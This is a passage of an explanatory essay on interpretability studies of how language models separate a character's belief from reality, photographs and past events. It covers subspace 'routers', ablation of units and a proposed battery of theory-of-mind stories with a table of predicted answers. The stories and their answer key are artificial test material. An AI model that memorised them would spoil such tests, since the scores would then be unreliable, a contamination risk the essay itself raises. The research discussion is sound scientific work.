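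| Qwen2.5-7B, reality | 77% | 2% |

With a router removed, the models tended to give the other colour, so a model without its belief router would answer questions about Anna with the true colour. Removing the wrong router or a random subspace had little effect. This is good evidence that the models use the routers, although Qwen2.5-7B wasn't very accurate even before the removals.

The belief router isn't tied to one verb either. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a router trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced".

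If a question is already about Anna's belief, adding the belief router from another story should not change the answer, but in Qwen it sometimes disrupted it. The researchers attribute this to donor stories that produce slightly unusual activations when the question already mentions a belief. In Mistral the answer stayed the same 67% of the time, compared with 63% for a random swap, a difference too small to be informative. The swaps can therefore do more than select a perspective, even if that is their main effect.

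Some independent evidence supports separate machinery of this kind. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent system that designed and ran experiments on language models, including the small model Pythia-1B. In one example, the text states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. Turning off one attention head reduced Pythia's accuracy on what such characters believe from 86% to 34%, but left its accuracy on the facts at 71%. Turning off three other heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%.

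That last figure needs caution because the only place the text mentions is the one James believes is correct. A model that could no longer retrieve facts from its training could score 100% by repeating that place. These tests also rely on facts from the model's training rather than the story, so the heads may not do the same job as the routers.

### Why a probe finds a difference that the slot doesn't control

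Another of the study's results seems to conflict with the claim that the value slot doesn't distinguish belief from reality. The researchers trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's activations at the colour word to tell whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. The probe was right every time in layers 1 to 28.

Both results can be true because the slot is only a small part of the activations at "blue", which also include information about earlier words such as "Anna believes". A probe can use any direction in which the two kinds of sentence differ, whether or not it affects the colour the model names. Work on other tasks has also found that probes can detect information that doesn't affect the model's answer.

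- *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features that a probe relied on most with those that most affected a model's choice between "true" and "false". They overlapped only weakly.
- *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. Late in those models, a probe could read the count accurately from parts of the activations that no longer affected the answer. Earlier parts affected the answer even though a probe could read little from them.

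The model may still represent the difference at the colour word. The search for the slot selected directions that change which colour the model names. A direction that only marked "blue" as Anna's belief wouldn't do that, so the search could have left it out. The model might still use such a mark to find the right colour when asked about Anna, much as a lookback uses an address to find the right word. Steele, Wen and Han suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't tested how attention heads use it.

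The division between slot and router matters when correcting an assistant that mixes up a user's mistaken belief with the facts. Adjusting the slot could change which time the assistant gives for a meeting, but one would need to adjust the router to help it distinguish questions about the real time from questions about the time the user had in mind.

### Beliefs about beliefs

An appendix reports a test of whether the model also uses the slot for beliefs about beliefs. In one kind of story, Ben thinks the cup is blue, Anna knows it is red, and the model has to say what Anna thinks Ben thinks. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a subspace trained on ordinary beliefs kept 90% of its effect on these questions, and one trained on these questions kept all of its effect on ordinary beliefs.

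But a model can get the right answer by ignoring the words "Anna thinks" and reporting what Ben thinks. It would then be answering an ordinary belief question in both cases, so we would expect the subspaces to transfer. When the researchers looked for a router, they used stories with three colours to separate the two levels. In Qwen2.5-14B, the nested belief had its own router, with no carry-over between it and the router for ordinary beliefs. They describe the results on nested beliefs as preliminary, and each comes from a single model.

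### How far the results reach

The study is a preprint. Its stories use a handful of templates, short names and a small set of colours. Steele, Wen and Han present it as a set of controlled tests, not a broad measure of how models reason about people. Nobody in the stories acts on a belief, so we can't tell from these tests whether a model combines beliefs with goals.

The experiments on activations used models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. The 7B Qwen model answered belief and reality questions accurately enough to meet the researchers' requirements in only one of five story samples. The 14B model met them in all five, with transfer between 0.89 and 0.96, so its results deserve more weight. Researchers can repeat the work with Steele's *Mental Spaces Corpus* (2026), which contains similar stories but not the exact ones used for the reported numbers.

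### What the sharing is evidence for

The shared subspace counts against the idea that models only record what people observed, since such a record would not include Anna's stated belief. The directions that control the model's answers about Carol, who saw the cup, also largely control its answers about Anna, who may never have seen it. Christensen and Michael's standard for representing beliefs requires a solver to handle information from very different sources, and this looks like a step toward meeting it.

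It is a short step, however, because a last-observation record gives the right answer to every inferred-belief question in the study. Carol saw one painting, and *r*(Carol, cup) is the colour of that painting. No character hears a rumour, trusts a misleading label or draws a conclusion from two other facts. The record would cover stated beliefs too if we added only the rule from the conflict test, which copies the stated colour into the character's entry. With that rule, the record would use the same entries for both kinds of belief, so we would expect transfer between them.

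The slot might not need entries for characters. If it represents which colour a word in the story refers to, swapping it has much the same effect as editing the story. Changing "blue" to "red" changes the right answer both in "Anna believes the cup is blue" and in "Anna paints the cup blue" when Carol is watching. The same kind of edit to the sentence about reality changes the real colour. This would explain why one subspace works for stated beliefs, inferred beliefs and reality, and why the shared part has about three dimensions. The paper also describes the swap as happening "at the moment of answering", when the subspace could simply hold the word the model is about to give.

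The sharing is therefore weaker evidence for belief attribution than it first appears. The router could provide better evidence, because it selects whose version of the facts the model reports. But the router experiments used only stated beliefs, so we don't know whether the router that selects Anna's stated belief would also select a belief that Carol formed by watching. If it did, the model would be treating stated and inferred beliefs alike in a way that a shared code for colours couldn't explain.

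Even then, the router might not be specific to beliefs. Anna's belief is one of many things that can differ from how the cup is now, and a painting of the cup is another. Steele, Wen and Han found a similar overlap between given and worked-out colours for paintings and hypothetical situations in their companion study, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026).

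## Whether models treat beliefs differently from photographs and past events

If a language model treats Sean's belief about his book as just another out-of-date record, it should use the same mechanisms to work out what he thinks, what an old photograph of the room shows and where the book was yesterday. If it attributes beliefs in a richer sense, we might expect some of those mechanisms to work differently for beliefs. People show some signs of such a difference. In one experiment, most of the autistic children passed when asked about photographs but failed when asked about beliefs.

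### Nine contexts for a cup

In their companion study, Steele and colleagues compared beliefs with pictures, earlier times and several other contexts. They were testing an idea from the linguist Gilles Fauconnier, who argued that phrases such as "in the painting", "yesterday" and "Alice believes" all open a *mental space*, a partial description in which something can differ from how it really is. Formal theories of meaning usually distinguish these phrases because they support different inferences.

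The stories give an object one colour in reality and another colour in one of nine contexts.

| Group | Contexts |
|---|---|
| What someone thinks or says | belief, reported speech |
| Pictures and fictions | painting, film, dream |
| Earlier times | past, yesterday |
| Possibilities | "if things were different", "possibly" |

For example, the model reads that a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting, then reads a final sentence that mentions the cup again. The main models were Qwen2.5-3B, Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters.

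At the final mention of the cup, Qwen's activations still contained both colours. A probe identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted one 94% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. The activations also encoded the context itself, such as reality or a film. A probe trained to distinguish those two contexts using some properties, such as height, could also distinguish them using others, such as wealth, with 83% accuracy in Qwen and 89% in Pythia.

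### Applying one context's router to another

The researchers then looked for each context's router, using the same search method as in their work on stated and inferred beliefs.

1. Train a subspace of eight directions on one kind of context, such as the hypothetical, until swapping it makes the model name the hypothetical colour.
2. Keep those directions fixed and make the same swap in stories with another kind of context, such as a belief.
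3. Count how often the answer changes to the colour from that context.
4. Repeat with a random subspace of the same size.

The last step matters because almost any swap changes some answers. In a related test on Qwen, even a single random direction changed 58% of them. The transfer index corrects for this:

transfer index = (*f*other − *f*random) / (*f*own − *f*random),

where each *f* is a share of answers changed. Suppose a subspace changes 100% of answers in its own kind of context and 83% in the others, while a random subspace changes 37%. The index is then 0.46 / 0.63, or 0.73.

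| Model | Answers changed, own kind | Answers changed, other kinds | Transfer index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% | 81–85% | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 100% | 92% | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 100% | 79–84% | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

The researchers decided before running the tests to count an index of 0.7 or more as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages were at least 0.7, but Qwen and Falcon3 each had at least one run below that. These swapping tests covered only five kinds of context, fewer than the probes did.

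Painting was a partial exception. In all three models, a subspace trained on paintings worked less well on other contexts than subspaces trained on those contexts did. This counts slightly against the record account, since a painting is the closest thing in the study to a photograph. But the difference is between paintings and the other contexts in general, so it isn't evidence that the models treat beliefs specially.

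Steele and colleagues tested whether models separate belief from other contexts in a special way and found no evidence that they do. Their probes for context transferred well within the four groups in the first table (0.89 to 0.92) and less well between groups (0.53 to 0.76). They transferred between belief and the hypothetical at least as well as between groups in general. In the swapping tests, transfer between belief and the hypothetical was slightly better than average in all three models.

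Belief and reported speech formed their own group, as did the other kinds of context. The model could be grouping them because both concern what is in somebody's mind, or just because the sentences have similar grammar. The group contains only two kinds of context, so we can't tell which.

### What the shared subspace could be doing

The standard stories contain two colours, only one of which is real. A subspace that made the model name the other colour would work equally well for beliefs, paintings and past events, even if it carried no information about which of these the story was about. Steele and colleagues leave open whether any two contexts that depart from reality have separate routers. A story in which a cup is red, Anna believes it is blue and a painting shows it as green would be more informative, because ruling out the real colour wouldn't be enough to choose between blue and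 green.

A further test suggests that the shared subspace handles more than records. The researchers trained a subspace on stories about the past and applied it to stories about the future, where it changed 81% to 90% of answers, depending on the model, compared with 27% to 33% for a random subspace. Nobody has observed a cup's future colour or the colour of a hypothetical cup, so if the same machinery handles these along with beliefs, it must do something more general than keep old observations.

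The transfer tests also measure only which colour a model names, but beliefs differ from pictures mainly in their effects. If Anna wants a blue cup and thinks this one is blue, she will probably take it, whereas a painting of a blue cup has no such effect by itself.

In another experiment in the study, models read an object's colour and a rule that blue and green things go to Anna, while red and brown things go to Ben. Intervening on one subspace in Qwen always changed the colour the model named but never who received the object. Intervening on a second subspace changed the recipient every time and the named colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where intervening on the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule at all.

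The part of a model that controls its report of a colour may not control the conclusions it draws from that colour. A model could use the same part to report the colour someone believes an object to be and the colour it has in a painting, but use different parts to draw conclusions from them. The sorting experiment doesn't test this directly, because its stories give a single colour and include no questions about what anyone believes.

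### What the larger models add

Models of this size are also poorly suited to testing belief attribution. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably infer what a character believed from what the character saw. The companion study's belief stories avoid this problem by stating the belief outright. The small models' transfer results therefore apply to stated beliefs, and don't show how those models would represent a belief that a character formed by watching.

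Steele and colleagues ran further tests on the value slot instead of the router, using larger models, mainly Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-24B. For each context, the text either stated the colour or left the model to infer it. With paintings, the model had to infer the colour from which source the painting depicted. The table shows how much of its usual effect each subspace kept in Qwen2.5-14B.

| Context | Stated subspace on inferred colours | Inferred subspace on stated colours |
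|---|---|---|
| Belief | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Hypothetical | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Painting | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The differences between the two directions vary across models. For instance, the large gap for the hypothetical disappeared in Mistral. But stated and inferred colours overlapped in every context, so this overlap isn't specific to belief.

A subspace trained on inferred beliefs had almost complete control (0.996) over inferred colours in paintings. On average, subspaces tested in a different context from the one they were trained on kept 88% of their effect when the route (stated or inferred) was the same in both, and 72% when it differed. Nearly all of that difference came from the inferred side.

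We would expect this result if the model handled "Carol saw the blue paint" and "the painting depicts the blue cup" in the same way. In both cases, a link to a source determines the colour, as it would in a record. However, the result comes from one model, and there is a simpler explanation. A model has to choose between possible sources when it infers a colour in these stories, but not when the text states a single colour. The extra overlap may reflect that choice and have nothing to do with records.

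Other tests combined two contexts. In one, a character used to believe that a cup was one colour and now believes it is another, so both answers are beliefs. The value slots for past and present beliefs largely overlapped, with a transfer of at least 0.90, but the routers didn't. Each router changed only the answers to its own question, in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and in an OLMo 2 model with 7 billion. The same pattern appeared when a story described what somebody thought a painting showed.

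These models therefore have more than one router for things that aren't real. This counts against the simplest reading of the small-model results, but it doesn't show that belief is special, because a painting of a photograph also had its own router. The training method picks out whatever distinguishes the two questions, so we would expect it to find separate routers whenever the model can answer both.

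For larger models, the only evidence is behavioural. GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept track of eight objects, each with a real colour and a painted one, without mixing them up, but we can't tell from their answers whether they use the same mechanism for beliefs.

### Removing units that respond to belief stories

Other researchers have borrowed the comparison between false-belief and false-photograph stories from brain imaging, instead of training a subspace. A *unit* in a language model is one position in a layer's list of activations. They can find the units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, set them to zero and see which abilities get worse.

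Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used 10 false-belief stories and 10 false-photograph stories from earlier work with people. They ran each story through a model and averaged every unit's activation over all the words. For each unit, they then calculated

*t* = (mean for beliefs − mean for photographs) / (standard error of the difference).

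They set the 1% of units with the highest *t* to zero. For comparison, they did the same with the 1% with the lowest *t* and with 15 random selections. The study included 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They tested the language models on three theory-of-mind tests (ToMi, OpenToM and FANToM) and the vision-language models on mathematics problems with pictures.

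Removing the units that preferred belief stories didn't reduce accuracy significantly more than removing the comparison units. On all three theory-of-mind tests, removing units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic reduced accuracy more than removing the belief-story units did. If a separate group of units were essential for reasoning about beliefs, and the method had found it, we would expect removing that group to reduce accuracy the most.

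The method may well have missed such a group. There is always a top 1%, even if no unit distinguishes beliefs from photographs, and 10 stories of each kind leave a lot of room for chance. The units with the lowest *t* also aren't a neutral comparison, because they responded more to photographs than to beliefs. If models process people's beliefs and old photographs in similar ways, removing these units could damage answers about beliefs too.

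### A larger search

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, had more success with a larger set of stories. They mainly asked whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for *pragmatics*, working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. To find units for theory of mind, they prepared four sets of stories. The set most relevant here has six conditions with 100 stories each. GPT-5 wrote the stories, using examples from earlier brain-imaging work.

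| Condition | Example | Role |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and someone moves them to a drawer | target |
| Desire | a coach hopes to hold practice outdoors | target |
| False photograph | a printed bus timetable is out of date | control |
| Description of a person | Nora wears a yellow raincoat | control |
| Description of something else | penguins swim with their wings | control |
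| Mechanical cause | a bottle of soda freezes and breaks | control |

The researchers recorded each unit's activation just before the model answered, and selected up to 1% of units with a significant difference in activation between the target and control stories. They then set those units to zero in 20 models and tested each model on 19 to 24 theory-of-mind and pragmatics datasets. For comparison, they zeroed an equal number of units whose activations differed least between the target and control stories.

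The next table shows the estimated loss on theory-of-mind tests and the range that, under their statistical model, has a 95% probability of containing the true value. The estimates are presumably in log-odds, the usual scale for this kind of model. On that scale, a loss of 0.34 would reduce a score of 70% to about 62%.

| Stories used to select the units | Loss compared with the intact model | Extra loss compared with removing the least responsive units |
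|---|---|---|
| The six conditions above, pooled | 0.34 (0.20 to 0.47) | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.40) |
| The same, with a stricter selection | 0.26 (0.13 to 0.40) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.27) |
| Economic games | 0.59 (0.46 to 0.73) | 0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) |
| Moral intentions | 0.19 (0.05 to 0.32) | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.02) |
| Irony and deception, pooled | 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.19 to 0.08) |
| Average over all eight selections | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |

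The units selected with the six conditions clearly matter for theory-of-mind tests. But the selection pools stories about beliefs and desires and compares them with a pool of four kinds of control story. A unit could therefore qualify without distinguishing false beliefs from false photographs, for example because it responds to descriptions of desires or responds less than usual to descriptions of animals.

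The stricter selection fits our question better because it is meant to pick units that distinguish beliefs from both photographs and descriptions of people. It compares each target with each control separately and takes the smallest *t* from these comparisons. As the paper defines the method, it then ranks units by the absolute size of that value, so a unit that responded much less to one target than to one control could apparently qualify too. With this selection, the extra loss was about half as large and only just reliable, though the difference between the two selections was itself uncertain. The stricter selection was also less stable when the researchers repeated it on different parts of the stories.

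### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict.

| | Jamaa and colleagues | Tsvilodub and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language models on theory-of-mind tests | 11 | 20 |
| Stories | 10 in each of two conditions | 100 in each of six conditions |
| Activations | average over the whole story | last position before the answer |
| Units removed | highest 1%, significant or not | up to 1%, only if significant |
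| Direction of the difference | more active for beliefs | either direction |
| Units for comparison | lowest *t*, and random | least responsive |
| Answers | a letter the model writes | the most probable of the given answers |
| Analysis | separate *t*-tests for each benchmark | one regression over models and datasets |

The larger study was more likely to detect a real effect. With 11 models in each *t*-test, a moderate loss could easily have failed to reach significance. Averaging over the whole story could also hide a response that occurs only when the model has to work out where Tom will look.

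On the other hand, the larger study used an easier comparison, with units that hardly change from one kind of story to another. Those units may carry little information that any task needs, so removing units that respond more strongly could do more damage, whatever they respond to. The random units and arithmetic units in the smaller study were a harder test of whether the effect is specific to thinking about minds.

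Tsvilodub and colleagues checked whether removing the units also harmed general language ability, using one test of grammar and one of simple inference between sentences. They found no reliable loss on average. They had predicted a larger loss on pragmatics than on these tests, but the evidence for that was inconclusive, at 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.41).

In a further check on 13 models, removing the units hurt performance most on *entity tracking* for most of the selections, including both based on the six conditions. In this task, the model reads what is in several numbered boxes and has to say what one of them contains. The task involves no characters or beliefs. Units that researchers found partly by using belief stories were therefore especially important for keeping track of what is where.

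This fits the idea that models rely on records to answer questions about beliefs, but it also fits belief attribution, because a system that attributes beliefs still has to remember which box the book was in. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatics may use entity tracking along with social reasoning.

### What shared and separate machinery can tell us

Even if future work finds that the routers for beliefs, photographs and past events overlap completely, that would not show that the model treats beliefs as records. Any system that answers a question about Anna's belief has to select her version of the facts and retrieve a value from it. It can use the same process for a photograph, much as a person can use the same memory to recall a friend's opinion and the contents of a letter.

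The difference might lie in what happens before and after retrieval. A passenger who has read an out-of-date bus timetable may doubt it or hear an announcement, and her belief affects when she walks to the stop. A model could represent all of this and still retrieve "four o'clock" the same way for the passenger and the timetable.

A model that uses the same mechanism for beliefs, photographs and past events could still understand aspectuality, as in Mitch's confusion about Charly and Samantha. In Fauconnier's theory, similar effects arise whenever language refers across two mental spaces. "In the portrait, the man with the beard is clean-shaven" makes sense because the beard identifies him in reality, not in the portrait. Steele and colleagues argue that the lack of a special boundary around belief supports this theory, but they didn't test any stories in which one thing has two names.

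Evidence that models use separate machinery for beliefs and photographs would be equally hard to interpret. The photograph stories in the smaller study had no people in them, so units that were more active for the belief stories could have been responding to names, pronouns or words such as "thinks". The larger study's descriptions of people reduce this problem, but they differ from the false-belief stories in other ways. The question about Tom is where he will look, while the question about Nora is what colour her raincoat is. A unit could distinguish the two kinds of story by responding to questions about what someone will do next.

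Even units that responded only when a person's information was out of date wouldn't show that a model attributes beliefs. A program could store what people last saw separately from what photographs show, and still only be keeping records of both. Removing the first store would damage its answers about people but not its answers about photographs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* takes no position on whether the states it locates count as beliefs.

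Neither of the two unit-removal studies reports how well models answered questions about photographs after the units were removed, so we don't know whether the removal impaired only answers about beliefs or answers about any out-of-date record.

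## A set of tests on which the two accounts disagree

If Ines sees ice in a bowl at noon and leaves the bowl in the sun, by evening she will expect to find water, but a photograph taken at noon will still show ice. The tests below use differences like this between a belief and a record to distinguish a system that attributes beliefs from one that only keeps track of what someone last saw. The set is a proposal assembled from published designs, so there are no results for it as a whole.

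A defender of the record account could explain almost any result by adding a rule after seeing it (the extension problem). The extended record in these tests therefore adds only three rules to the plain record, all fixed in advance.

1. When someone tells a character where a thing is, copy that into the character's entry.
2. Keep a separate entry for each name a person or thing has.
3. When a character goes straight to a thing and finds it, assume that the character's entry was already correct.

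### The items

Each story about a belief has two or three versions. The first story is about a change that the absent character would expect.

> At noon on a hot day, Ines puts a bowl of ice cubes on a garden table in full sun and goes to work. A minute later, her brother puts the bowl in the freezer. At five o'clock she is still at work. Does she think the bowl contains ice or water?

She thinks the bowl contains water, although it contains ice. In the other version, her brother leaves the bowl alone and the ice melts, and the right answer is still water. BigToM's stories tend to involve changes that the character doesn't expect, so a record of how she left things gives the right answer. In two that Zhu and colleagues reprint in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a power surge heats a potter's kiln overnight and a sudden cold spell wilts a florist's flowers.

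The next story is about news that arrives by phone.

> Petra leaves her bicycle in the shed and goes away for the weekend. Her landlord moves it to the cellar. Her flatmate Jonas, who is at home, phones her and says it is in the garage. Where does Petra think it is?

The real place, the last-seen place and the place Jonas names are all different, so a solver can't pass by naming the real one, as it could in Ullman's phone story. In a second version, the landlord has moved the bicycle to the garage and Jonas is right. In a third, the bicycle is in the cellar again, but Petra knows that Jonas has been abroad for a month and is only guessing. She has no good reason to change her mind, so she should still think it is in the shed.

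Tariq has to work out where something is by elimination.

> Tariq's grandmother tells him that she has hidden a ring in a red, a green or a white tin. Before he starts looking, his cousin secretly moves the ring from its tin to a vase. Tariq opens the red tin and the green tin, and both are empty. Where does he think the ring is?

He thinks the ring is in the white tin. In the other version, his cousin leaves it there, and he is right. Butterfill and Apperly suggest that infants could have attributed similar reasoning to the woman in the experiment with two toy penguins. Reasoning by elimination involves no mistake about identity, so testing for that mistake requires a separate story.

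> Dana has only ever seen the singer Rex Vale in a mask. She watches him go into his dressing room. He takes off the mask, leaves by the back door and goes to a café. Dana walks into the café and sees her plumber, Mr Cole. She doesn't know that Mr Cole is Rex Vale. Where does she think Rex Vale is?

She thinks he is in the dressing room. In the other version, a friend in the café tells her that Mr Cole is Rex Vale, so she thinks he is in the café.

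Belief is aspectual, so "Dana thinks that … is in the café" is what *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) calls a *referentially opaque* context. Photographs are different, since a photograph of Rex Vale in his dressing room is also a photograph of Mr Cole there. Steele and colleagues say that opacity is the sharpest difference between belief and the other contexts they compared.

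In the fifth story, the solver has to infer a belief from an unexpected search.

> Vikram leaves his passport in a desk. While he is out, his wife moves it to a safe. He comes home, says he needs his passport, walks past the desk and searches a suitcase. As he walked past the desk, where did he think the passport was?

The story never explains why he thinks the passport is in the suitcase, but his search makes little sense otherwise. In a second version, he walks past the desk, opens the safe and takes the passport out, so he must have thought it was in the safe. In a third, he says he needs a clean shirt and searches the suitcase. That search is no evidence of where he thinks the passport is, and he presumably still thinks it is in the desk. A solver that always names the place he searches will get this version wrong.

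Finally, each story has a matched photograph.

> At noon on a hot day, Ines photographs a bowl of ice cubes on a garden table in full sun and goes to work. By five o'clock the ice has melted. Does the photograph show ice or water?

Ines's photograph shows ice, but a solver that answers "water" about Ines only because ice melts in the sun may also answer "water" about the photograph.

### What each account predicts

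The table assumes that each solver makes no slips. Where it lists several places, the account gives no reason to choose between them.

| Story and version | Really | Last-observation record | Extended record | Perceptual access rule | Belief attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice: moved to the freezer | ice | ice | ice | water | water |
| Ice: left in the sun | water | ice | ice | ice | water |
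| Phone: Jonas is mistaken | cellar | shed | garage | shed or garage | garage |
| Phone: Jonas is right | garage | shed | garage | shed or cellar | garage |
| Phone: Jonas is guessing | cellar | shed | garage | shed or garage | shed |
| Ring: moved to the vase | vase | no entry | no entry | any tin | white tin |
| Ring: left in its tin | white tin | no entry | no entry | anywhere else | white tin |
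| Names: Dana doesn't know | café | café | dressing room | café | dressing room |
| Names: Dana finds out | café | café | dressing room | café | café |
| Passport: he searches the suitcase | safe | desk | desk | desk or suitcase | suitcase |
| Passport: he finds it in the safe | safe | desk | safe | desk or suitcase | safe |
| Passport: he wants a shirt | safe | desk | desk | desk or suitcase | desk |
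| Photograph of the ice | water | ice | ice | no prediction | ice |

The two ice versions together distinguish four strategies, while either version alone would only separate them into two groups. A record of what Ines last saw gives "ice" both times, and belief attribution gives "water" both times. The perceptual access rule gives "water" and then "ice", because it treats Ines as mistaken whatever has happened to the bowl. A solver that always names the true state gives "ice" and then "water".

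The phone story needs its third version because the extended record and belief attribution agree on the other two. These two accounts disagree on seven of the 12 belief versions. In two of those seven, the ring versions, the extended record has no entry for the ring, so a solver using it would have to guess.

### Controls

Before asking about Ines, one should check that the solver knows ice melts in the sun, using a question with no character in it. For example, if a bowl of ice cubes stands in full sun from noon to five on a hot day, what does it contain at five? The other stories need similar questions. If a ring is in one of three tins and two are empty, where is it? If Mr Cole is Rex Vale and Mr Cole is in the café, where is Rex Vale?

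A correct answer about a false belief should count only if the solver also gets the true-belief version right. Gandhi and colleagues scored BigToM this way because a model that missed a change in the story would otherwise get credit for understanding that the character had missed it. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) uses a second question in its false-belief items, partly because a solver could otherwise pass by assuming that the main character will make mistakes.

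BigToM also replaces the important event in some stories with an irrelevant one, such as a musician starting to play while Noor makes her latte. In the passport story, Vikram's wife could water the plants instead of moving the passport. If the solver's answers about Vikram changed, it would be reacting to the mere presence of an event.

Researchers should randomize the order of the places in each story and of the answers in each question, and report the score for each order, because an average can hide large differences between them. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 88% on questions about what one character thinks another believes about an object. When the stories were about a change of location instead, it scored 57% to 65%, and its accuracy differed by 60 to 70 percentage points depending on the order in which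 the story mentioned the places, because it was mostly answering by position.

The wording should also be new for each round of testing. Trott and colleagues wrote their passages so that GPT-3 could not have seen them, but later models could have, because the passages are now public. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same 192 passages to compare 17 model variants, and notes that leaked test items are hard to control for in most models because developers release too little information about them. The ice and bicycle stories above will have the same problem once models can learn from them. Filling templates with new objects, places and causes would help, but people need to check the resulting stories. About 3% of the tests in BigToM, which GPT-4 helped to write, contained common-sense errors.

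Researchers should then score only the stories whose control questions the solver answered correctly. They should apply the same rule to people and models, which Trott and colleagues did not do when they compared people with GPT-3. They should also report how many stories the rule removes, since a model that passes the controls only on the easiest stories could look better than it is.

### How many stories are enough

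This calculation is an illustration with an assumed error rate. Suppose two accounts predict different answers to every question, each question has two possible answers, and a solver that follows either account slips 10% of the time. If the slips are independent, we can classify the solver by whichever account matches most of its answers. With an odd number *n* of questions, the probability of choosing the wrong account is

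P(wrong) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) · 0.1ᵏ · 0.9ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where *k* is the number of slips and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of *n*.

| Questions | Chance of choosing the wrong account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 0.3% |
| 9 | 0.09% |

Five questions are therefore enough to get below 1%, but only if the solver follows one of the two accounts, and it might instead be guessing. Telling guessing from belief attribution requires a stricter pass mark, and 19 out of 25 would do. A solver that guesses would pass 0.7% of the time, and one that attributes beliefs but has a 10% chance of getting each question wrong would fail just under 1% of the time.

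Slips are unlikely to be independent if the questions resemble one another. A model that doesn't infer how hot the garden is will get every rewording of the ice story wrong. The 25 questions should therefore come from 25 different situations, such as milk left out of the fridge or a candle left burning. Using 25 situations for each of the five belief stories requires 300 passages across the 12 versions, plus 125 photographs. If the control questions remove a fifth of the situations, researchers should start with 32 for each story.

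Asking a model the same question many times is no substitute for testing it on new situations. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) sampled 20 answers from each model for every version of 14 stories. The 280 answers per model for each version gave a good estimate of how reliably the model answered each story, but they still covered only 14 stories. The researchers' statistical analysis allowed for this by giving each story its own baseline.

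### A matching test inside the model

The same contrasts can test a model's internal state, by checking whether the directions that select a belief formed by seeing also select beliefs from other sources. The earlier experiments found two parts, the router and the value slot. The router is the better target because the value slot controlled answers about reality as well as belief, so we would expect it to transfer to almost anything.

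The test stories need three colours, because with only two, a model could find the believed colour by ruling out the real one. In each story, the cup is now red, an old photograph shows it green, and Anna thinks it is blue.

| Source of Anna's belief | What the story says |
|---|---|
| Seeing | She watches Ben paint the cup blue, then leaves. |
| Testimony | She has never seen the cup. Ben phones and tells her it is blue. |
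| Inference | She knows that a set has one yellow, one white and one blue cup. She has seen the yellow and white ones, and this is the third. |
| Expectation | She knows that Ben paints the cup blue every Friday, and it is Friday. |

The procedure follows the published one closely.

1. Check that the model can say what colour Anna thinks the cup is, what colour it really is and what colour the photograph shows.
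2. Using only the stories about seeing, find a subspace at the last word of the question that changes the answer from the real colour to the one Anna believes.
3. Keep that subspace fixed and apply it to the other stories, where the model has to complete "The cup is".
4. Count how often the answer becomes blue, green or the colour from the donor story.
5. Train another subspace on the photographs and test it on Anna's beliefs.

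Researchers can score the results with the transfer index, using limits fixed in advance. Under the limits from the two studies by Steele and colleagues, an index of at least 0.7 would count as sharing, one below 0.3 as separation, and anything in between as undecided.

The comparison needs more than one random subspace. In the study of nine contexts, three random directions applied at the same layer changed between 2% and 57% of answers, so Steele and colleagues used 20 random directions for their steering tests. They also searched only linear subspaces, because a search without that limit can match any network to any procedure.

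| Where the subspace trained on seeing also works | What this would mean |
|---|---|
| On no other kind of story | The model selects observed beliefs in their own way, as we would expect if it keeps a record and answers other questions by other methods. |
| On testimony only | The result fits an extended record, in which hearsay fills the same entries as seeing. |
| On photographs but on no other source of belief | The subspace selects stored observations, whether a person or a camera made them. This would favour the record account most. |
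| On all sources of belief but not on photographs | The model selects a person's view however that person formed it. This would favour belief attribution most. |
| On all sources and on photographs | The model has a general way of selecting anything that differs from reality, which is compatible with both accounts. |

A positive result would still require a check on the wording of the questions. If every training question contains "Anna thinks", the subspace may only make the model answer as if it had read those words. Some questions should therefore ask what Anna would say or which cup she would pick. A negative result would count only if the subspace worked on new stories of the kind it was trained on, such as testimony stories. Otherwise the method may have failed to find anything.

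Another check is to change the evidence in the story. If Petra learns that Jonas is abroad, the model's answer should change from "garage" to "shed", and so should the location the subspace selects. The published test of this kind changed only which painter a character saw.

### An extended record could still copy the answers

Someone who thinks AI systems only keep track of what a person last saw can add a rule to that account for melting ice and another for empty tins, so a perfect score on a published list of tests wouldn't settle whether the systems attribute beliefs.

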